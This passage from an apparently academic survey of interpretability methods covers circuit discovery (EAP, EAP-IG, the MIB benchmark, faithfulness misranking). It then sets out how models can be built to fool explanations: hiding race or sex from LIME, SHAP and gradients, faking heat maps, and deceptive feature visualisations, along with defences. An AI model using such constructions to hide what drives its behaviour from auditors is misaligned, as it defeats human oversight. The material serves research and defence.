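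The score predicts how much patching that edge would change the loss, assuming the loss changes linearly. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out that this is almost the same calculation as gradient times input, with edges in place of input features. It also has the same weakness of giving an edge a score near zero if the loss is flat at the clean prompt.

Their remedy, EAP-IG, borrows the averaging step of Integrated Gradients. It blends the embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, runs the network on each blend, and averages the gradients:

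(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v L(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), for k = 1 to m

Here e and e′ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. Hanna and colleagues found that m = 5 was enough.

EAP and EAP-IG differ mainly in the averaging that makes Integrated Gradients complete, so comparing them is the closest thing to a controlled test of one part of an axiomatic method.

### Whether completeness carries over to edges

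Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) state in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that EAP-IG satisfies the completeness and sensitivity axioms. The completeness claim is mostly false for the formula above.

The scores of all edges can't sum to the change in loss, because an effect that passes through three edges in a row is counted three times. A more sensible requirement is that the scores sum to the change in loss over any set of edges that every route from input to output crosses exactly once.

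EAP-IG meets this requirement for the edges that leave the input embeddings. By the chain rule, the gradients for those edges add up to the gradient with respect to the embeddings. The blends lie on the straight line between the two prompts, so the scores for those edges add up to the ordinary Integrated Gradients total, which is complete if there are enough steps.

The proof doesn't hold deeper in the network. EAP-IG averages the gradient while the embeddings move at a steady rate, then multiplies that average by the whole change in a unit's activation, as if the activation had also moved at a steady rate. For example, a toy network might have an input x, one unit u = x², and a loss of u². Corrupting the prompt changes x from 1 to 0, so the loss falls by 1. The network has only one route, so each of its two edges should get the full credit of 1. The table ignores signs and assumes many steps.

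| Method | Edge from x to u | Edge from u to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Actual effect of patching | 1 | 1 |
| EAP | 4 | 2 |
| EAP-IG | 1 | 2/3 |

At the blend x = t, the gradient for the second edge is 2u = 2t², which averages 2/3. EAP-IG is closer than EAP on both edges, but it isn't complete on the second.

Seth and colleagues wrote a different formula, in which the receiving component's input, rather than the embeddings, moves in a straight line. The scores of all edges into v then do sum to the effect of replacing v's whole input, which is a local kind of completeness. The variant EAP-IG-activations has a similar property because it moves a layer's activations directly. It gives the second edge in the toy network a score of 1, but it is slower because it repeats the averaging for every layer.

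### MIB's scores for circuits

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, lets researchers compare circuit-discovery methods on the same terms. It includes pretrained language models with up to 8 billion parameters, fixed prompt pairs for patching, and public leaderboards with a private test set. Its circuit tasks are indirect-object identification, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

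Let m be the logit difference between the right answer to the original prompt and the right answer to the corrupted one. MIB measures the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything patched. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full network. A value above 1 means that it does the task better, which can happen if the circuit leaves out components that favour the wrong answer.

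A single value of f depends on how many edges the researcher decided to keep. MIB therefore has each method produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plots f against the proportion kept. It summarises the curve in two ways:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and it rewards finding components that help with the task.
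- The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best, and it rewards behaving like the full network, including where the network does badly.

For example, a method whose circuits all had f = 1.5 would score very well on CPR (1.5) but poorly on CMD (0.5).

Both scores measure agreement in outputs. To test methods against a known mechanism, the benchmark includes one network trained using InterpBench's method to follow a simplified indirect-object circuit. A method's score on this network is the probability that it ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge from outside it, so guessing scores about 0.5.

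The table gives results for the indirect-object task. The learned-mask method trains a number for each edge, which determines whether to keep the edge. The information-flow-routes method keeps an edge if the sender's output resembles the receiver's input, and it uses no patching.

| Method | Known circuit | GPT-2 small: CMD | GPT-2 small: CPR | Qwen-2.5 0.5B: CMD | Qwen-2.5 0.5B: CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
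| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 1.21 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.01 | 1.63 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

Exact patching computes the effects that EAP only estimates, and it produced the best circuits on GPT-2 small, but it did worse than guessing on the known circuit. *MIB* suggests two reasons. The method was so slow that it had to use fewer examples, and the effect of patching one edge may not predict the effect of patching many together very well.

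Information flow routes show the opposite pattern. They ranked the known edges as well as EAP-IG did, but their circuits for GPT-2 small and Qwen were much less faithful. The two tests used different networks, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that success on one kind of test is weak evidence of success on the other.

### What averaging the gradient adds

Averaging usually helps when the test is agreement in outputs. EAP-IG had a higher CPR than EAP on all 11 combinations of model and task in *MIB*. On CMD, it did better on four, the same on four and worse on three. Gupta and colleagues tested five discovery methods on 16 InterpBench networks and found that EAP did poorly, while EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, a slower method that patches edges one by one and deletes those that barely affect the output.

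The largest differences come from Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They ran both methods 30 times on each of 14 tasks, using the same prompts, and required circuits of the same size. They then measured held-out agreement: on new prompts, how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact network, with everything outside the circuit patched from other prompts. (For Greater-Than, where the network completes a range of years, they measured how often the circuit's end year was later than the start year.)

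| Task | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|
| InterpBench task 97 | 25.82% | 100% |
| InterpBench task 113 | 59.07% | 100% |
| Eight other InterpBench tasks, average | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| Indirect-object identification | 90.47% | 98.07% |
| Greater-Than | 95.79% | 99.70% |
| Completing Python documentation | 27.93% | 34.50% |
| Predicting acronyms | 84.26% | 83.00% |

EAP-IG did better on 13 of the 14 tasks, although the gap was large on only a few. Completeness may not be the reason, because the two methods differ in other ways that could explain the results.

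One factor is the loss. On the InterpBench tasks, Geng and colleagues used the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Hanna and colleagues had warned that EAP can't use the divergence from the network's own normal output, because on the clean prompt that divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. EAP-IG avoids the problem because its blended prompts give different outputs. EAP still did well on eight InterpBench tasks, so its scores there can't have been pure noise, but a weak or missing gradient might account for its failure on task 97.

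EAP-IG also used 30 gradients where EAP used one, and took most of them far from the clean prompt. A single gradient taken halfway between the clean and corrupted prompts would avoid flat regions at the clean prompt but would not be complete in general. Comparing this method with EAP-IG would help show whether the full average matters or only the move away from the clean prompt.

The known circuit in *MIB* gives a little evidence on whether completeness helps. EAP doesn't satisfy completeness, EAP-IG satisfies it only at the input, and EAP-IG-activations satisfies it at every layer. If completeness improved the scores, they should rise in that order, but they were 0.73, 0.71 and 0.81. The ranking may not be reliable, because this is one small network and EAP's score rose to 0.78 when it patched with averages instead of a corrupted prompt. For now, averaging gradients looks like a useful fix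 for flat regions, but there is no good evidence that completeness is why it works.

### Overlap with a reference circuit

One way to test a circuit discovery method is to measure how much it recovers of a circuit that people have already worked out by hand. Hanna and colleagues concluded that this overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness. On GPT-2 small, EAP and EAP-IG both recovered most of the components in the known circuits, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful on many tasks.

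In the four-unit network that computes whether two bits differ, two correct circuits can have no units in common, while a circuit made of two identical units fails even though it shares half its units with a correct one.

The published circuit used as a reference may also be a poor account of the network's behaviour. Geng and colleagues found that the published circuit for completing Python documentation agreed with the intact network on only 34% of held-out prompts. Three of the four discovery methods they tried did slightly better on average. A method that recovered the published circuit exactly would have received a perfect overlap score, even though that circuit disagreed with the network on most held-out prompts.

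Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied what differences between circuits mean. They used a copying task in which the network sees A B C D, then later A B C, and must predict D. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with prompts made from rare words, common words or groups in between, plus a mixed control. Three runs for each model and condition gave 75 circuits.

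The circuits were less specialised than they looked. Those for rare words were systematically larger, and circuits for different groups of words contained different edges, but edges found with one group also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most groups alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between rare and common words showed that their internal representations were interchangeable. Repeated runs on the same group of words also gave different circuits that worked equally well.

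To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that the rules used different components, and the same tests found the difference. This makes the negative result for copying more convincing, though they didn't look for specialisation within components or at particular word positions. A circuit found by one run is therefore better described as one of several that would work. This fits the many-to-many relationship between circuits and algorithms in smaller networks.

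The study also found that a common way of scoring circuits hides this. Many researchers keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, including edges the method didn't select. These extra edges raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Known circuits have the same ambiguity, because even when researchers chose the mechanism, what counts as the circuit depends on whether they describe it by components or by edges. The listed circuit for InterpBench task 97 has 20 edges, but Geng and colleagues found that keeping only those edges can drop signals that the circuit's components normally send. They had to keep 127 edges to reproduce the circuit's behaviour exactly.

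### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Many discovery methods use faithfulness scores to guide their search, and researchers use them to choose which result to publish. If better circuits don't get higher scores, improving the search won't help. Geng and colleagues tested whether they do by comparing pairs of circuits of the same size, so neither had the advantage of more edges.

For each circuit S, they computed two numbers:

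- F(S), the faithfulness score, is the negative KL divergence between the outputs of the intact network and the circuit on 100 validation prompts. They computed it separately with resample, mean and zero patching.
- Q(S) is the held-out agreement, computed on 100 other prompts and always with resample patching.

A pair is misranked if Q is higher for one circuit and F is higher for the other. A score that ordered circuits at random would misrank about half of all pairs, or fewer if some pairs tied.

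One experiment used circuits made by randomly replacing between one edge and 75% of the edges in known circuits. No discovery method was involved, so any misranking came from the score. With resample patching, F misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits on the four pretrained-model tasks, and 0.7% to 16.3% on the ten InterpBench tasks.

They then compared circuits from four discovery methods. Edge-SP learns which edges to keep. The table gives the share of misranked pairs.

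| Models | Method | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| Pretrained | EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| Pretrained | ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Pretrained | Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |
| InterpBench | EAP | 7.2% | 10.8% | 29.5% |
| InterpBench | EAP-IG | 2.5% | 2.4% | 5.7% |
| InterpBench | ACDC | 8.4% | 25.6% | 51.9% |
| InterpBench | Edge-SP | 16.2% | 15.4% | 38.9% |

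EAP-IG's misranking rates on InterpBench are low partly because most of its circuits had perfect agreement, and tied pairs count in the total but can't be misranked. On task 111, where its circuits did differ, the rate with resample patching was 21%.

Changing the formula for the score didn't solve the problem. With resample patching on the pretrained models, the logit difference misranked 16.4% of pairs and a similar measure based on probabilities misranked 17.6%, compared with 18.0% for the KL divergence.

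The resample results are less alarming than the rates alone make them seem, because the losses were usually small. Among the discovered circuits for pretrained models, the median misranked pair differed by 0.67 percentage points in Q. On a task with one answer per prompt, that is a difference of two answers out of 300, since each prompt was patched from three others. Only 36 of 959 misranked pairs differed by 5 points or more. Some misrankings are probably due to chance, and others arise because F compares whole probability distributions while Q depends only on the top answer.

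Zero patching performed much worse. In the experiment with edited circuits, it misranked 53.4% of pairs on Greater-Than, and the circuit it preferred had a Q about 26 points lower on average. On InterpBench task 93, it ranked the known circuit below an edited circuit that was worse in 71.7% of comparisons, and the average drop in Q in those cases was 61 points.

The way InterpBench networks are trained may explain part of this. Components outside the circuit can supply a constant that the circuit relies on. Patching from another prompt or with an average preserves the constant, but zero patching removes it. On task 93, mean patching never ranked the known circuit below a worse one.

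But Q is also measured with patching. When F uses zeros and Q uses other prompts, a misranking shows that the two patching procedures give different results, and attributing it to the zeros assumes that resampling is the better standard. There are good reasons to assume this, but resampling isn't an independent check on the mechanism. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the network's answers without using the same mechanism, so their result concerns behaviour.

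This disagreement is to be expected if, as Miller and colleagues argue, the patching procedure partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. For example, when *MIB* patches from a prompt in which a new name replaces the repeated one, the circuit has to supply the information about which name was repeated, but the patched components supply whatever the two prompts share. With zero patching, the circuit would have to supply the shared information too.

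### Restoring the context

Geng and colleagues blame misranking on what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the network, and patching replaces those signals with inputs the components would never normally get. Suppose circuit A always gives the right answer but needs a steady signal of 1 from outside, while circuit B is right 80% of the time without it. If patching removes the signal, A may fail completely, and B will look more faithful.

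To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs from the discovered circuits. The circuits in each pair differed by at least half a point in Q, and F misranked them on both the validation and the held-out prompts, which excludes many chance reversals. They then restored some of the intact network's signals on edges outside the circuits. They grouped these edges by the component each one enters, and for each pair they tried up to 50 random selections of between 5% and 80% of the groups.

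In 96 of the 100 cases, some selection made F rank the better circuit higher on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups, typically the edges into a single component, was enough. With resample patching, 49 of 50 cases were reversed, so taking replacement values from real prompts doesn't avoid the problem.

This is good evidence that F depends heavily on a few signals from outside the circuit. It is weaker evidence that distorted signals caused the original mistakes, because the search had up to 50 chances to find a selection that reversed the ranking. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would help, because if it reversed most of those too, the 96 cases would show only that rankings are easy to change. Restored signals can also carry information that the circuit could never compute by itself, as Geng and colleagues point out, so restoring context can't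 serve as a better faithfulness score.

If a circuit needs a particular outside signal to work, one could also argue that the source of that signal belongs in the circuit. The patched score would then correctly penalise the circuit for omitting it. Geng and colleagues suggest that explanations should list such supporting inputs separately from the components that do the main computation.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

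Researchers can also test whether a single circuit has the properties claimed for it, rather than rank it against others. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned three of these properties into statistical tests: the circuit preserves the network's behaviour, the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and the circuit contains nothing unnecessary. They tested six circuits from earlier research. The synthetic circuits, which people had written into the network, had these properties, while the circuits discovered in trained transformers had them to varying degrees.

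The synthetic circuits act as a control because they show that a circuit can meet the standard. When a discovered circuit doesn't meet it, either the discovery method missed something or the trained network doesn't confine the behaviour to a small set of components, and the tests can't distinguish between the two. The second explanation is plausible even if the discovery method is perfect, because trained networks often have backup components.

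### Causal variables without a known answer

MIB's other track tests methods for finding where a network stores a variable of an algorithm, such as the carried 1 in addition. The score for most tasks is interchange intervention accuracy, measured only on inputs that the network answers correctly.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B as averages across layers, with the best layer in brackets. The position variable is where the right answer appears in a list of four choices. The country variable is the country a city is in.

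| Method | Answer position | Carried 1 | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) |
| Selected neurons | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 53 (59) |
| Selected principal components | 72 (83) | 37 (56) | 48 (54) |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 50 (57) |
| All activations | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 47 (53) |

Distributed alignment search usually did best, as expected, since it trains its directions on the same kind of swap that the test uses. Sparse-autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. This second comparison is fairer because the features and neurons were both selected in the same way from a fixed set of candidates.

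These networks have no known correct answer to check against, unlike the network with a known indirect-object circuit. *MIB* acknowledges that the track depends on the assumption that the networks implement the algorithm, and that Llama may have no carry variable. It still predicts that beating these results will require "genuine progress". But the parasite maps found for the same variable would have counted as an advance on a leaderboard that ranks methods only by swap accuracy.

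## Models built to mislead explanations

An axiom that holds for every model also holds for a model built to deceive. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness on both a fair loan model and a rigged one, so checking that the scores add up can't show which one a bank is using. A developer may want to rig a model because hiding its reliance on race or sex can be easier than removing it. Researchers have built such models to see how far explanations can differ from what a model actually does. Their results are also relevant to models that nobody has tampered with, because each attack exploits an assumption that ordinary training doesn't enforce.

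### Models that agree on all real data

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that scores loan applicants by sex (1 for men, −1 for women) and income (between 0 and 1). Before conversion to a probability, the score is 0.9 × sex + 0.1 × income, and its gradient makes the discrimination obvious.

To hide it, the bank adds a third feature, tax paid, which always equals 0.4 × income. The quantity 0.4 × income − tax is then zero for every applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing any decision. The new formula is 0.9 × sex + 400.1 × income − 1,000 × tax. The table gives the Integrated Gradients scores for a man with an income of 0.5, using a baseline of zeros.

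| Feature | Original formula | Rigged formula |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Income | 0.05 | 200.05 |
| Tax | 0 | −200 |
| Total | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Both columns satisfy completeness, but in a chart of each score as a share of the total size, sex's share falls from 95% to about 0.2%.

Implementation invariance holds too. It requires equal attributions only for models that agree on every input, and the two formulas differ on impossible ones. For example, for a man with an income of 0.5 who paid 0.3 in tax, the original gives 0.95 and the rigged formula gives −99.05. The rigged scores are also functionally faithful to the rigged formula, since changing tax alone would change its output a lot. They mislead because no applicant can change tax alone. This breaks the assumption that a model's behaviour on impossible inputs is a guide to its behaviour on real ones.

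Anders and colleagues prove a general version of this result for data that lie on a d-dimensional surface within a D-dimensional input space, where d is much smaller than D. For any classifier and any target explanation, there is another classifier that has exactly the same outputs on the surface and whose explanation differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most d/D.

The proof uses coordinates fitted to the surface. The first d run along it, and each of the others measures distance from it in one direction. If z is one of these distances, adding v × z to the model changes nothing on the surface, where z = 0, but choosing v can give the slope in that direction any value. The data therefore fix only d of the D slopes. After rescaling so that every slope lies between −0.5 and 0.5, each fixed slope adds at most 1 to the squared error and the others add nothing, so the average over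 all D slopes is at most d/D. For 784-pixel images near a 30-dimensional surface, that is about 0.04.

The manipulation can't change the slopes along the surface, and can only swamp them. In the bank's formula, sex keeps its score of 0.9.

The theorem covers plain gradients, gradient times input and one version of LRP. Anders and colleagues prove the result for Integrated Gradients only for models like the bank's, but they also included the method in their experiments. They retrained image classifiers to keep their outputs while making every heat map look like the number 42. The maps' similarity to the target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. When they targeted Integrated Gradients, accuracy fell from 94.72% to 94.65% on clothing images and from 92.47% to 91.62% on CIFAR-10. Averaging gradients along a path gave little protection because the path can leave the data surface and completeness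 fixes only the sum of the attributions.

### Hiding race from LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by running the model on altered copies of the input, many of which look nothing like real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this with a model that first classifies each input as real or altered. It then applies a biased rule that uses only race or sex to real inputs, and a harmless rule that uses an unrelated feature to altered ones.

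For such a model, exact Shapley values can give the highest score to a feature that never affects the output for real people. Suppose race and eight perfect proxies for it always have the same value, 0 or 1, in real data. The model outputs that value if all nine features agree, and otherwise outputs an unrelated feature, u. Shapley values for an input of all ones, with a baseline of all zeros, average the effect of switching each feature from 0 to 1 over every possible order. Switching on u changes the output whenever some but not all of the other nine are already on, which happens in eight of u's ten possible positions in the order. So u scores 0.8, and race scores about 0.02. The scores sum to 1, as they should. The dummy axiom gives a score of zero only to features that never affect the output, so it doesn't apply to u, which does affect the output for combinations of features that don't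 occur in real data.

Slack and colleagues tested the attack on data about criminal defendants (COMPAS), US communities and German loan applicants. The table gives the share of held-out cases in which the attack displaced race or sex from first place in the explanation. Agreement, in the last column, is how often the model built to fool SHAP gave the same answer as the biased rule.

| Dataset | LIME, one unrelated feature | SHAP, one unrelated feature | SHAP, two unrelated features | Agreement, SHAP attack |
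|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested | 80% |

The models built to fool LIME agreed with the biased rule on every held-out case, so LIME's explanations were wrong about the decisions people would receive. The SHAP results are less clear. If the harmless rule matches the biased one half the time by chance, 75% agreement means the model applied the harmless rule to about half of the real communities. An explanation that names the unrelated feature is then partly correct.

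Slack and colleagues think SHAP resists attack better because of local accuracy, its version of completeness. They argue that it spreads credit over several features when no single one explains the prediction, so race is harder to remove entirely. If they're right, this is a rare case of a proved property giving some protection against deception, but they didn't test their reasoning separately. The attack with two unrelated features still succeeded in about two thirds of cases.

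### Retrained image classifiers

As earlier sections showed, GradCAM's heat maps change when a model's weights are randomised, which is a point in its favour. It also means that someone who controls the weights can control the map. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) retrained three ImageNet classifiers with a penalty on their heat maps. One version of the penalty pushed the highlighted area to the edge of the picture, wherever the object was. The table shows how often this succeeded on 10,000 validation images, judged by a threshold that Heo and colleagues chose.

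| Network | GradCAM fooled | Accuracy before and after | LRP fooled | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 89.2% | 72.4%, 71.5% | 87.5% | 72.4%, 71.8% |
| ResNet50 | 97.3% | 76.1%, 74.2% | 83.2% | 76.1%, 73.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 81.8% | 74.4%, 73.7% | 26.6% | 74.4%, 72.5% |

Another penalty swapped the explanations for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in images that contained both. With LRP, the swap worked on about 95% of test images for VGG19, about a third for ResNet50 and none for DenseNet121.

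Retraining changes the function, so the new maps might correctly describe a new way of classifying images. Heo and colleagues checked this for a DenseNet121 manipulated to fool GradCAM, by removing pixels and measuring the drop in output. Removing pixels in the original map's order had almost the same effect on the original and manipulated networks, while using the manipulated map's order had less effect than removing pixels at random. Although removing pixels creates unnatural images, the two networks seem to have relied on much the same regions. Decision boundaries that classify the same images equally well can have very different slopes, so accuracy evidently doesn't determine gradients.

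### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation explains a unit inside a network instead of a single prediction. A program starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it until it activates the unit as strongly as possible. People read the result as a picture of what the unit detects. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which that picture is unrelated to how the unit responds to photos.

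Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. A small added classifier, E, outputs 1 for photos and 0 for the synthetic images that arise during visualisation. With a number k at least as large as any activation of D or F, the deceptive unit computes

A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F + kE − k)

For a photo, E = 1, so the first term is 0 and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E = 0, so the second term is 0 and A equals D. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photos, while its visualisation shows a donut. Geirhos and colleagues modified every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1 in this way, and ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

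They also misled visualisation without using a classifier. In a ResNet-50, they gave each unit in one layer an extra component that stays at zero on natural images and switches on only at the much higher activations that visualisation produces. All 512 units then had nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy didn't change. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) shows that ordinary retraining can be enough to mislead visualisation. In one network, retraining steered the visualisation of a "wolf spider" unit towards a Dalmatian, while the network remained about 75% accurate.

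These visualisations correctly show where the unit's activation is highest, but they fail because a function's maximum reveals little about its other values. Geirhos and colleagues prove this for a user who knows a unit's highest and lowest activations and the images that produce them. If the user predicts the midpoint of those two activations for every new image, the error is never more than half the range. No other rule has a smaller worst-case error, even if the user also knows that the unit is a neural network, or that its response never falls as the input rises.

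The proof needs only two functions on the interval from 0 to 1. One stays at 0 until x = 1/2 and then rises in a straight line to 1. The other rises to 1 by x = 1/2 and stays there. Both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 1/2 their values are 0 and 1, so any prediction for that point must be wrong by at least 1/2 for one of them. Tilting the flat parts slightly makes each function's extremes unique and barely changes the gap between the functions at x = 1/2. Geirhos and colleagues can guarantee exact predictions only for constant functions and for straight lines in one variable.

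The theorem concerns the worst case, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often trained networks resemble it. In experiments they cite, people who used visualisations to predict which of two images activates a unit more strongly did better than chance. A test on an unmodified Inception-V1 is more worrying. In the first two thirds of its layers, the activations for photos of a class were about as similar to those for photos of other classes as to those for the class's own visualisation. The visualisation's activations became more similar to those for photos of its class only in later layers.

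Altering a model can also mislead tests by intervention. Adding an inert neuron was enough to make an alignment map connect a subject's gender with the number of a verb. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) compares patching results for a language model and a version altered for privacy. The overall pattern remained, but its sharpness and stability changed. That alteration wasn't meant to mislead anyone, so the comparison is weak evidence about what a deliberate attack on patching could achieve.

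### Attacks that change only the input

Other attacks alter the image being explained rather than the model. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an explanation fragile if another image that looks the same to a person and gets the same label can have a very different explanation. They searched for such images by repeatedly nudging every pixel, within a small limit, in the direction that changed the explanation most. The attack worked on plain gradients and also on Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, whose scores satisfy completeness.

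Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further by choosing what the new explanation would look like. In one case, they gave a photo of a dog the heat map of a cat from another photo. They tested six explanation methods on VGG-16 with 100 pairs of images each. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's outputs was around 0.001.

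They traced the problem to curvature. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface curves sharply, a short move along it turns the gradient a lot while the output stays the same. On a circle of radius r, for example, moving a distance s turns the perpendicular direction by s/r radians. If r is 0.01, a move of 0.01 turns it by about 57 degrees.

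Dombrowski and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let h(p) be the gradient at p, scaled to length 1, and let d(p, p₀) be the length of the shortest path from p to p₀ along the surface. Then

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| d(p, p₀) ≤ βC d(p, p₀)

Here λ is the largest curvature nearby, and C is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The bound applies to networks that use softplus, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)), a smooth version of ReLU that approaches it as β grows. ReLU has kinks, where the curvature is infinite, so the bound doesn't protect a ReLU network. The path along the surface can also be much longer than the straight line between two images, so very similar images can have different explanations even when the curvature is modest.

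These attacks refute the assumption that an explanation of one image also applies to others that look the same. A doctor who uses a heat map to decide where to take a biopsy relies on this assumption. The attacks don't show that any explanation is false, since the gradient may really have changed direction.

Researchers have begun to test internal explanations in the same way. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes four attack scenarios and reports that an attacker can alter inputs to manipulate the concepts a sparse autoencoder finds in a language model. As with the paraphrase tests, this instability alone doesn't show that the autoencoder is unfaithful.

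### Prompts on which published circuits fail

A search for bad cases can also use ordinary inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looks for prompts on which three published circuits differ most from the full model. For each task, it pairs each of 1,000 prompts with each of another 1,000 that supply the patched activations, and tests all million pairs. The table shows the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's.

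| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object identification | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Even the mean divergences are high. If the model were certain of the right name, a divergence of 5.15 would mean the circuit gave that name a probability of about 0.6%. In the worst-case prompt, Sean goes to a house with Tiffany and then gives a basketball to someone. The model predicts "Tiffany", but the circuit ranks "them" highest.

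Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the worst indirect-object prompts often involve a kiss or a necklace, and suggested that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The ten worst pairs fit this explanation only loosely, since four involve a basketball and another four use the same sentence about a kiss. In all ten, the answer is also a woman's name and the patched prompt typically has male names, so the names' gender may matter as much as romance.

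Part of the divergence arises because this experiment mixed prompts freely when patching, whereas the published circuits were tested with prompts that shared the original's place and object. With matched prompts the averages improved, but the worst indirect-object pair was still more than 15 standard deviations from the mean, and the circuit sometimes gave a name from the patched prompt with high confidence. The Greater-Than circuit did much better. Its first choice matched the model's even in the ten worst cases, where the start year was late in the century and the patched year was early.

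The same paper calculates how many samples are needed to support a claim about rare failures. With 1,049 independent samples, there is a 95% probability that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. Sampling takes less computation than Hadad and colleagues' certificates, and it works on any model that people can run. But it covers only prompts drawn from the same distribution, and it gives no bound on the worst 1%. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest using worst-case scores to guide circuit discovery but haven't yet tried it.

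### Restricting explanations to realistic data

Attacks that alter the model to manipulate its attributions depend on how the model behaves away from real data, so one defence is to ignore that region. Anders and colleagues remove the part of the gradient that is perpendicular to the data surface. They prove that two models with the same outputs on the surface then have the same gradient explanation. In the bank's case, both formulas give 0.9 for sex, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for tax, which exposes the discrimination again.

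This repair gives tax a non-zero score, even though the original formula doesn't use tax. The projected explanation describes how the output varies among real applicants, but it can no longer show which of two linked features the formula uses. The same is true of SHAP's conditional definition. It averages only over real data, so in the ten-feature example it would give u no credit if u is independent of race. It would also split the credit equally among race and its eight proxies.

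The defence also requires knowing where the data surface is. For handwritten digits and clothing, Anders and colleagues estimated it from each image's nearest neighbours. For CIFAR-10, they had to train extra networks, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They also attacked the projected explanations directly and found them much harder to manipulate than ordinary ones, although not immune. For Integrated Gradients, the proof holds only if the baseline and the whole path lie on the surface, which is rarely true.

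Slack and colleagues provide separate evidence that realistic inputs matter. They weakened the detector in their COMPAS model and found that both LIME and SHAP identified race again once the detector could no longer tell altered inputs from real ones. Only a fairly accurate detector fooled LIME, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) above about 0.8. SHAP began to be fooled at about 0.45, but only a very accurate detector hid race from it completely. Changing the methods' settings did not make up for unrealistic inputs. The attack on LIME worked equally well across a wide range of neighbourhood sizes, and a background of all zeros made the attack on SHAP more effective.

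### Smoothing and stability guarantees

Because the curvature bound is proportional to β, Dombrowski and colleagues propose computing explanations on a copy of the network in which softplus with a small β replaces ReLU. Lowering β to about 1 restored the original heat maps for manipulated images, and attacks designed for the smoothed method were much less effective. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but takes 10 to 50 runs instead of one. They prove that the two methods are equivalent for a network with a single unit if SmoothGrad uses a suitable noise distribution.

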